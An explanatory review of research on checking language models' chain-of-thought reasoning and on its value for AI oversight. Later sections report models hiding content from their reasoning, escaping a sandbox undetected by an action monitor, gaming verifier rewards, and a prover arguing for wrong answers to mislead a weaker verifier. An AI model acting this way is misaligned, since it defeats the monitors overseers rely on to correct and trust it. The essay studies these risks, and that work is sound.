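A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers. These numbers, called activations, determine the model's output, but a single number rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers therefore train a second network to translate the activations into features. Ideally, each feature is active for one recognisable concept, such as Texas or multiplication.

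An attribution graph maps how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output. *Circuit Tracing* draws these graphs using a "replacement model", in which a transcoder, a component with interpretable features, approximates part of the original network. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. When Claude is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas become active before it answers "Austin". Swapping them for California features changed the answer to "Sacramento", which confirmed that the model was using the intermediate step.

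The arrows in an attribution graph show influence, while those in a dependency graph show logical support. The two can differ even when the answer is right. To add 36 and 59, Claude estimates the total and works out the last digit in parallel, but when asked how it did this, it describes carrying the 1. A verifier of the written sum only needs to check whether the answer is 95.

### Verification by computational graph

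Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether attribution graphs reveal faulty steps. They used one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a transcoder for each layer. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 can be active at once.
2. At the end of each reasoning step, a program traces influence backwards from the model's next prediction. The resulting graph links input tokens, active features and possible outputs, and the program keeps the parts that account for most of the influence.
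3. The program summarises the graph as a list of numbers, including how many features are active and how strongly, how confident the prediction is, and how densely the graph is connected.
4. A classifier learns from labelled steps which of these numbers go with errors.

The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

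| Problems | Share of steps that are wrong | AUROC, best other method | AUROC, attribution graphs | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 0.2% | 58.8% | 75.9% | 79% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 1.2% | 76.5% | 92.5% | 37% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 62.6% | 70.2% | 80% |

The graphs did best on all three sets, but errors are so rare that most flagged steps would be correct. On arithmetic, with a threshold that caught 95% of the wrong steps, only about 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong.

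The other methods all used the model's output probabilities or activations. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the graphs with a PRM or a prompted judge that reads the step, so the results don't show that graphs beat ordinary verifiers. The GSM8K labels came from another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, after a manual review. The paper gives no agreement figure for that review.

### A forecast or a check?

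In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues drew the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being judged. On GSM8K, the classifier's AUROC with this graph was 70.3%, almost the same as with the graph drawn afterwards. A classifier can't check a step that doesn't exist yet, so on these problems it may mostly detect when the model is likely to fail. On arithmetic, drawing the graph afterwards raised the AUROC from 86.0% to 92.5%, so the later graph contains some extra information about the step.

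The shape of the graph contributed less than how active and influential its features were. Removing the measures of shape lowered the arithmetic AUROC from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing the measures of feature activity and influence lowered it to 88.3%.

The classifier also transferred poorly between types of problem.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
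| Boolean | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |

Classifiers trained on Boolean problems did worse than guessing on GSM8K, and those trained on GSM8K did worse than guessing on Boolean problems. A classifier that had learned to check inferences should work on all three sets. Training on all three recovered most of the performance, which suggests that one classifier can learn several patterns of error if it has labelled examples of each.

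Some errors may leave no unusual pattern. If a model misreads the school question and writes 12 × 9 = 108, its multiplication may run normally on the wrong number. The subtraction in an accumulation error such as 98 − 15 = 83 may also run normally. Zhao and colleagues did not test accumulation errors, because they discarded all steps after the first error. Annotators had often disagreed about those steps.

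### What interventions add

A correlation between a feature and an error doesn't show that the feature contributed to it. Changing the feature and letting the model continue is a more direct test, and Zhao and colleagues report two cases.

In the first case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It wrote 5 + 9 = 14, then 7 × 14 = 98, which is true but ignores the brackets. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers found a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In the second case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)) and treated the leading minus sign as "subtract from −1", which gave −42. When they strengthened a multiplication feature, it wrote −1 × 41 = −41.

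These cases show that the features influence which operation the model writes next. They are weaker evidence about the classifier, because it scores summary statistics of the whole graph rather than the meaning of any one feature. The researchers also knew the right operation when they chose which features to suppress or strengthen. To show that the method can repair reasoning in general, they would have to apply a fixed rule to many flagged steps, and to correct steps to see how often it breaks them.

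### Validity, style and plausibility

An internal signal can also track something that only tends to accompany valid reasoning. *Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) treats a model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others, as a graph, and measures how smoothly the activations vary across this graph as the model reads a formal proof. A simple threshold separated valid from invalid proofs with 83% to 86% accuracy on proofs not used to choose the measure or the threshold.

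However, people had written most of the valid proofs, and models had written all the invalid ones. To separate the effect of logic from that of authorship, Noël took 40 valid human proofs and deleted steps or substituted wrong lemmas. In a 1B Llama model, the share of rapid variation in the activations rose from 0.331 to 0.378, so authorship is not the whole explanation. But the edits also made the text less coherent, which could also have raised the share. The labels are questionable too, because Noël reclassified 33 to 51 rejected proofs as valid, depending on which model processed them, although a proof's validity doesn't depend on the model.

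Plausibility may be another confounder. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested models on syllogisms such as "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats". This argument is valid if there are any canines, though its conclusion is false. When it answered without writing out its reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B accepted every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61% of valid arguments with a false conclusion.

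The researchers then found a direction in the model's activations that represents "valid" by subtracting the average activations for arguments the model called invalid from those for arguments it called valid. They found a direction for "true" in the same way. Across two models, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical, compared with between -0.17 and 0.17 for two unrelated concepts. Adding the "true" direction to the activations also changed verdicts on validity, so the overlap affects the model's behaviour.

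A classifier that predicts validity from activations may therefore partly detect whether the conclusion is believable. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy was 35 percentage points higher when plausibility and logic agreed than when they conflicted. The gap shrank to 10 points when the model reasoned in writing first.

### VERITAS: putting the computation into words

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced VERITAS, which expresses activations as words. It uses a "Jacobian lens", which estimates how each layer's activations tend to affect the model's later output and finds the words they make more likely.

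VERITAS compares pairs of chains for the same question, one faithful to the model's reasoning and one not. For each layer and each fifth of the chain, it finds words that match the difference between the two chains' activations, such as "text", "provided" and "assess". Given a new chain, it measures where these words match the activations, which words match best, and how the matches change across layers and through the chain. A simple classifier uses these measurements to predict whether the chain is faithful.

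This differs from predicting whether the reasoning is sound, since VERITAS should accept a chain that accurately records a miscalculation.

Averaged over five datasets, VERITAS had a balanced accuracy of 74.9% with Qwen3-4B and 73.7% with Llama 3.1 8B. The best other methods scored 65.5% and 64.4%. Prompted judges averaged about 58% and 50%, but they were small models with reasoning turned off. The scores also favour VERITAS slightly because the researchers reported its best combination of measurements for each setting.

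On four of the datasets, VERITAS kept 88% to 90% of its accuracy when tested on a dataset it had not trained on. These figures overstate how well it transfers, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A fall from about 72% to 64% loses roughly a third of the advantage over guessing.

VERITAS also doesn't usually have access to the computation that produced the chain, because Wang and colleagues took chains from a range of models and fed the finished text to Qwen or Llama. When another model wrote the chain, any information VERITAS uses about it must come from the question and the text, even if the activations make that information easier to detect.

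*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares two graphs of the same chain, one based on attribution graphs and one on the model's representations of the written sentences. A large mismatch suggests that the chain is unfaithful. But in both graphs, every sentence has an arrow to the next, and the other arrows depend on how similar two sentences' representations are. In the school chain, an arrow would run from the number of pens to the number of pencils, although neither supports the other. The comparison may show that the text and the computation differ, but it can't show whether 81 follows from 96 and 15.

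### LCoT-GV: a graph of the written steps

*LCoT-GV* builds its graph from the text alone, and its arrows are closer to those of a dependency graph. The program splits a long chain at words such as "So" and "Wait". A small language model then judges whether recent earlier text entails or contradicts each new step. The program links the step to up to three earlier steps that seem to entail it and up to two that seem to contradict it. A graph neural network, which passes information along these links, predicts whether the chain's final answer is right.

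The training labels depend only on final answers, so the faulty school chain that ends in 3 would be labelled correct. LCoT-GV could detect a contradiction between two steps and still learn to ignore it if chains with contradictions often reach the right answer.

On 8,000 chains, half of them with right answers, average accuracy was 77.0%. It ranged from 69.7% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, to 87.6% on programming problems. For the two models tested this way, chain length alone predicted whether an answer to a programming problem was right with 78% to 82% accuracy, so much of the 87.6% may not come from the links.

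Structure added little elsewhere. When the researchers replaced the meaning of each step with data such as its position and number of links, average accuracy fell to between 53% and 55%, close to guessing. Removing the contradiction links from the full method lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points. To measure the value of the remaining links, the researchers would also need to test a version that uses the same steps without any graph.

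Position can also matter more than logic. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that a step's relative position accounted for 54.9% of the importance of graph features in correct chains and 22.8% in incorrect ones, where links between steps mattered relatively more. A classifier that relies on position might therefore wrongly change its verdict when two independent steps are swapped.

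### The strictness of a verifier

Activations can also show how a verifier reaches its verdicts. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied verifiers that write a paragraph about each step before naming the first error. They call wrongly accepting a whole solution an under-critical mistake, and wrongly rejecting one an over-critical mistake.

In one under-critical example, a solution simplifies (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44 instead of *x* + 59, and the verifier approved this with a faulty calculation of its own. In an over-critical example, it rejected the area of a 4-by-5 rectangle because it considered the labels in the diagram ambiguous. The verifier's paragraphs seemed to justify verdicts it had already reached, so the researchers looked for a signal at the paragraph break before each paragraph.

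They had the same verifier check each flawed solution 16 times and kept the cases in which it sometimes found the error and sometimes passed the solution. The strictness direction is

*d* = average activations before correct rejections − average activations before false acceptances.

Both averages come from the same solutions, so differences between problems are unlikely to explain the signal. The researchers used sound solutions to build a leniency direction in a similar way.

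They then steered the verifier by adding one of these directions to its activations at every paragraph break. For Qwen3-8B on the MATH part of ProcessBench, the best settings reduced under-critical mistakes by 33.3% or over-critical ones by 56.5%. Making the verifier stricter tended to cause more false rejections, and making it more lenient tended to cause more false acceptances. After steering, the verifier correctly recalculated the bandage problem from the first example, so steering can affect the checking as well as the verdict.

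Zhou and colleagues developed VerifySteer to reduce the trade-off. A small classifier uses the verifier's activations to estimate whether the whole solution is correct. VerifySteer then makes the verifier stricter or more lenient, or leaves it unchanged. It intervenes only at paragraph breaks that don't already match the chosen direction. The table gives ProcessBench-style scores.

| Verifier | Test | Prompt alone | Majority vote | VerifySteer |
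|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | ProcessBench | 25.1 | 26.0 (4 checks) | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | ProcessBench | 69.9 | 72.2 (4 checks) | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | Hard2Verify | 29.1 | 31.2 (8 checks) | 33.4 |
| FARE-20B | Hard2Verify | 41.5 | 42.7 (8 checks) | 51.1 |

VerifySteer matched or beat majority voting with much less computation. The largest gain was for FARE-20B, a model already trained as a verifier. Steering raised the share of errors it located from 28.5% to 37.3% (14 more out of 158), still under half. The share of sound solutions it passed rose from 76.2% to 81.0% (two more out of 42).

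The experiment shows that the signal before a paragraph influences the verdict, which a correlation alone could not establish. It doesn't show that the verifier decides without checking, because the verifier has already processed the whole solution by that point and the signal may partly reflect an error it has detected.

VerifySteer could make a judgement less faithful while making it more accurate. Its first estimate uses the whole solution, including the final answer, and affects how strictly the verifier treats every step. The school chain contains the error 96 − 15 = 83 but reaches the right answer, 3. If that answer makes the solution look correct, VerifySteer may make the verifier more lenient on the faulty step, where it should be strict. Separate results for the flawed ProcessBench solutions with right answers would help test this.

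### Access and cost

| Method | Whose internals it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | the model that wrote the chain | transcoders trained on 32 H200 GPUs, then a graph for every step |
| VERITAS | any open model that can read the chain | labelled chains, then one pass over each new chain |
| LCoT-GV | none of the writer's | up to three minutes per chain on one older V100 GPU |
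| VerifySteer | the verifier | about 11,000 labelled solutions, then roughly the cost of one normal check |

Only someone with a model's weights, such as its developer, can draw attribution graphs of its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as a scientific instrument that takes too much computation for routine verification. VERITAS and VerifySteer take much less, and outsiders can use them on chains from closed models because they only need access to the internals of the reader or verifier.

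Attribution graphs are also incomplete. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it found might be artefacts of the tools. People needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. A classifier removes the need for a person to read every graph, but it can't detect errors in computation that the graph leaves out.

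## How far can faithful verification support oversight of AI systems?

Outsiders cannot read the activations of a closed model, but they can check its written arguments. Verification is also attractive for oversight because the people or programs overseeing a model may be less capable than it is. Someone who could never have found a long proof may still be able to confirm each of its inferences, and can then accept the conclusion if the steps are small enough and none are missing. If a step fails, they know where the argument went wrong, and a dependency graph shows which later steps to distrust.

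### Helping people find the faulty step

Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, which displays premises and errors, to help people do this. They first surveyed nine experienced users, who said chains were too long and had trouble connecting conclusions to premises when the model corrected itself. ReasonDiag marks suspected errors in red and draws arcs to the steps that rely on them. It puts a red outline around steps that look correct but depend on an error.

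Sixteen people from fields such as finance, engineering and biochemistry then used the tool on two flawed chains. In a 97-step arithmetic solution, a mathematics student followed the red path back from the answer to a subtraction in which the model had not reduced a digit after borrowing from it. In a chain about baseball statistics, another participant noticed that the model had introduced a figure with "I'm not sure" and later treated it as fact, without any new evidence.

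On a 7-point scale, participants rated ReasonDiag 6.25 for locating wrong steps, 6.00 for judging correctness and 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. These ratings don't show that people found more errors with the tool, because no comparison group read the plain text. A comparison would be valuable, since only about three in ten of the sentences it flags are errors. Chen and colleagues observed that participants recognised wrong facts immediately when they saw the evidence, but took longer to recognise subtle logical errors, which sometimes required knowledge of the subject.

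Breaking an argument into steps doesn't always make people reliable judges of it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Overseers also need the chain itself, because a verifier that receives a summary can judge only the summary. Not every company provides the chain. Chen and colleagues' survey of seven providers in March 2026 found that programmers could get the raw reasoning of models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral, but only summaries from OpenAI and Google, and nothing from xAI.

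### Did the chain produce the answer?

The main limit is that the reasoning a model wrote may not be how it reached its answer or chose its action. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues studied this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), using small models they trained with rewards for correct final answers.

Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), tests whether the answer depends on the chain. The researchers cut the chain off after each token, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability it gives to the answer it originally reached. Then

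CIR = (1/*T*) Σₖ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T),

where *T* is the number of tokens in the chain, *p*ₖ is the probability after *k* tokens and *p*_T is the probability after the full chain. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model gives its answer a 10% chance during the first four fifths of the chain and 95% after that. Its CIR is about 0.34, using natural logarithms. If the probability starts at 90% instead, the CIR is below 0.01, because the model had practically settled on its answer before it wrote anything.

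The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the chain contains enough information to determine an answer. The researchers delete the answer from the chain and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A chain with faulty steps can still score 1 if it points clearly to one answer.

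The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. Training improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18, while SR fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On the tasks where both ended low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well as training it with reasoning. In geometry, the reasoning chains began to include concrete equations, but in matrix puzzles they often shrank to vague plans even as accuracy improved.

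These results come from small models on puzzles they could partly solve without a chain of thought, so a stronger model may depend much more on its reasoning when a problem is hard for it. A low CIR can also have a harmless cause, such as a model finding the answer early and using the rest of the chain to check it. The problem seems fixable, at least in small models, because a little training on good examples beforehand raised both CIR and SR. Adding the two measures to the reward also raised them, without reducing accuracy.

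*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* examines every step as well as the answer. It compares how well the model predicts a step from the question alone, from the question and the step's premises, and from the question and all earlier steps. Let *D*₂ be the information that the premises add to the question, and *D*₁ the information that the other earlier steps add to the premises. The unfaithfulness of the chain is

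*D*₁ / (*D*₁ + *D*₂),

with both quantities summed over all the steps and the answer. It is the share of the model's dependence on earlier text that the stated premises don't explain. In the school chain, step 4 has steps 2 and 3 as its premises, so any further help that the model gets from step 1 counts towards *D*₁.

To test the measure, the researchers gave a 30B Qwen model its own earlier answer, told it that an expert agreed, and instructed it not to mention this. The unfaithfulness of the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, from 2.9% to 6.2% on a set of Olympiad problems, and from 5.5% to 7.7% on questions that combine facts from several articles. A hidden outline of the solution instead raised the unfaithfulness of the whole chain, most clearly on the factual questions, from 26.0% to 32.8%.

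The measure therefore responds to hidden help, but the averages shifted too little to show that it could identify individual affected chains. Ordinary chains already scored 18% to 26%, and part of that may be harmless, because a model can copy notation or phrasing from an earlier step without using that step as a hidden premise.

Unfaithfulness had no consistent relationship with whether the answer was correct, so a right answer is poor evidence that the model followed its chain of thought. Unfaithfulness was also hard to reduce through training. For a 4B model on MATH, ordinary fine-tuning raised the unfaithfulness score from 17.3% to 19.8%, and the best of the new training methods still raised it to 18.3%.

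### Support for a conclusion, but no evidence of motive

A sound argument supports its conclusion regardless of how the model found it. A user can therefore decide whether to accept a claim by checking its support, without knowing how the model produced it. Zhang and colleagues call this "verifiability without transparency". For a theorem or a calculation, checking the argument may be all an overseer needs to do.

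Actions are different, because more than one can usually be justified. Suppose an AI agent orders a school's pens from one of three suppliers and explains that this supplier is the cheapest and can deliver by Monday. Both claims may be true and the argument may be sound, but the agent could have chosen for another reason and found the justification afterwards. A verifier can't object to a reason the agent never wrote down. It might also pass a well-reasoned plan with a harmful goal, since it checks inferences and the goal is a premise.

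Unlike a verifier, the monitors Korbak and colleagues describe depend on the chain reflecting the model's real reasoning. An overseer could investigate an agent's motive by changing the facts and running it again. If the agent still chose the same supplier after the price doubled, the price was probably not the reason. Methods that read activations may also help, though current tools are limited.

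Rejecting a chain says equally little about motive, because an unsound chain may come from an honest mistake.

### A thinner written record

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged in May 2026 that existing oversight techniques largely worked but relied on properties of current models, such as text-based reasoning, that might not last. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the institute in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

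Models can now solve much harder problems without showing any working. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models omit content in ordinary use.

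If the reasoning is missing, an overseer can monitor the model's actions instead, but this is becoming less reliable too. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The institute tested a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try.

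The loss of visible reasoning is a greater problem for detecting motives than for checking conclusions. If a model solved a problem silently, a developer can ask it to write out a full derivation for a verifier to check. But the derivation may have little to do with how the model found the answer, so it can't replace the missing record of the model's reasoning. The verifier also has to notice when the derivation skips something, which the judges in *C2-Faith* did poorly.

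Training can also change the reasoning that monitors read. Rewarding a model when its reasoning passes a verifier gives it an incentive to write whatever scores well, and models trained against a PRM have already learned to do so. It would be safer to apply the verifier to a separate proof or explanation, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does with its proofs, and to exclude the reasoning from the reward. Yu and colleagues' extra rewards also act on the reasoning. They encourage the model to use its chain of thought and make it informative, which is a better target than a verifier's approval, but researchers should still test whether these rewards change what the model leaves out.

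### Verifiers weaker than the model

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers typically use one frontier model to monitor another. But for the most capable models, an overseer may have only a weaker verifier. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested a method for such cases, Prover-Verifier Deliberation, in *Trust but Verify*. One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports the answer with three to five claims. A second model, often a smaller one, accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. If challenged, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer. The exchange ends in rejection if the verifier reaches no verdict within 12 rounds.

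Sedoc and colleagues treat an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. The table shows how well this worked on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a harder test covering many academic fields. The last two columns, from Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the runs, show how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged.

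| Test | Prover and verifier | Accuracy, accepted unchanged | Accuracy, all others | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 15% | 67% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 4% | 54% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 | 57% |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 32% | 25% |
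| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 37% | 73% |

Haiku's verdicts separated correct answers from wrong ones on GPQA but not on HLE, where the answers it accepted were slightly less likely to be correct than the others. That difference could be due to chance, but the verdicts were clearly of no use on HLE. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged the claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess. With a stronger pair of models, the verdicts were informative on HLE too, so their usefulness depends on how competent the verifier is on the questions. Even then, the verifier accepted more than a third of the wrong answers.

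An overseer might not notice that a verifier had stopped working. Sedoc and colleagues call the collapse of the accuracy gap a signal that requires no ground truth, but calculating the gap requires knowing which answers are right. An overseer would therefore need solved problems of similar difficulty, which may not exist for the questions that matter most.

Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on each GPQA question. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these answers, and 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model. The difference could be due to chance. These rates are low, but Haiku was competent on GPQA, and the researchers didn't repeat the test on HLE.

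Asking Sonnet the same GPQA question eight times gave about as much information as the verifier. When all eight answers agreed, they were right 91.5% of the time. But the two methods make different mistakes. In one comparison, all eight samples agreed on a wrong answer to 12 questions, and the verifier rejected the prover's answer on 8 of them. The verifier also rejected the prover's answer on 27 questions where all eight samples agreed on the right one. These figures all measure the accuracy of answers, so they don't show whether the verifier accepted an answer because the claims supported it.

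### When do small checks add up to a guarantee?

Prover-Verifier Deliberation has no guarantee, because there is no known limit on how often the verifier will accept a bad argument. Zhang and colleagues work out what a human reviewer would need to get such a guarantee. In their main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no overlap between two of Lee's sessions, then repeatedly picks one at random and checks it by comparing the schedule with the records.

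If there are *J* requirements and the schedule has a conflict, each pick finds a broken requirement with a probability of at least 1/*J*. A correctly performed check therefore passes a bad schedule with a probability of at most *q* = 1 − 1/*J*. People make mistakes, so let *c* be the lowest probability that the organiser performs a check correctly, whatever the model replies. The limit then becomes

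*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1, divides it by *q̄* after each passed check, and rejects the schedule if any check fails. They accept the schedule when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable rate of false acceptance. If the schedule is bad, the score cannot grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This bound holds even if the model adapts its replies to mislead the organiser.

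False rejections compound here too. If an honest model provides usable records with probability at least *a* in each round, a sound schedule passes all *K* checks with probability at least (*ac*)^*K*.

With 100 requirements, *c* = 0.9 and δ = 5%, the organiser needs 332 passed checks in a row before accepting a schedule. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would let a bad schedule through at most 1% of the time. With either method, the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule is practically zero, because a single slip by the organiser might cause a false rejection.

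Random checks work better when each one is likely to reveal an error. To check the product of two matrices, for example, a reviewer can multiply both sides of the equation by a random vector, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with doing the full multiplication once for the same total effort. Under their assumptions about human reliability, the five checks accept a right product at least 91.1% of the time and a wrong one at most 3.3% of the time, compared with up to 6.2% for the full multiplication. Halving the assumed mental load of the full multiplication removes the advantage, and nobody has tested these assumptions with people.

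A written chain of reasoning is usually more like the schedule than the matrix product. One bad inference can be anywhere among hundreds of sound ones, so a few random checks will probably miss it, and a case the chain omits won't be among the steps to check. An average success rate from a user study isn't enough for the guarantee either, since *c* has to hold even when a model words its replies to make them hard to check.

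### Uncertain evidence and value judgements

New information can undermine an inference from ordinary evidence, whereas a valid step in mathematics stays valid whatever else the reader learns. Suppose the school infers from an invoice that 12 boxes of pens arrived. The inference is reasonable until someone finds a note saying that the caretaker sent one box back. A verifier given only the invoice will pass the step and miss the reason to doubt it. Showing a verifier only a step's stated premises is therefore riskier for such inferences than for a calculation.

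Labelling each step as correct or incorrect also hides how uncertainty accumulates. If a chain has five steps and each is 90% likely to be true given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true is about 59%. Passing every step as reasonable would make the conclusion seem more certain than it is, so a verifier would need to report how strongly each step is supported.

Dependency graphs should still be useful for this kind of reasoning, because they can reveal evidence that a chain counts twice. Suppose two reports record that 12 boxes arrived, and each report is four times as likely if 12 boxes did arrive as if they didn't. If the reports are independent, they turn even odds into 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the second report copies the first, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. A graph that traced both reports to the same source would reveal the double counting.

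Sedoc and colleagues found that verification varied by subject. For the stronger pair on HLE, the answers accepted unchanged were more accurate than the others by 49 percentage points in mathematics, 24 in the humanities and social sciences, and 17 in biology and medicine. In engineering they were 24 points less accurate, but there were only 25 questions. The questions in every subject have a single correct answer, so they are easier to judge than open questions about evidence or policy.

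For value judgements, there may be no correct answer to compare with. If a chain concludes that the spare pens should go to the pupils who have the fewest, a verifier can check how many pens are left and whether the facts about the pupils have a source. It can also flag that the conclusion relies on a principle of fairness, and flag an inconsistency if the chain applies that principle to one class but not to another. But it cannot establish that the principle is right. If careful reviewers disagree about that, as they may, "false acceptance" has no agreed meaning, and any labels for training a verifier would reflect somebody's values.

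Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements from their guarantees. Chen and colleagues haven't tested ReasonDiag on subjects such as legal argument, where they suggest a tool may need to show how plausible each step is instead of marking steps as wrong. In these cases, a verifier could list the assumptions that decide the conclusion and leave people to judge them.
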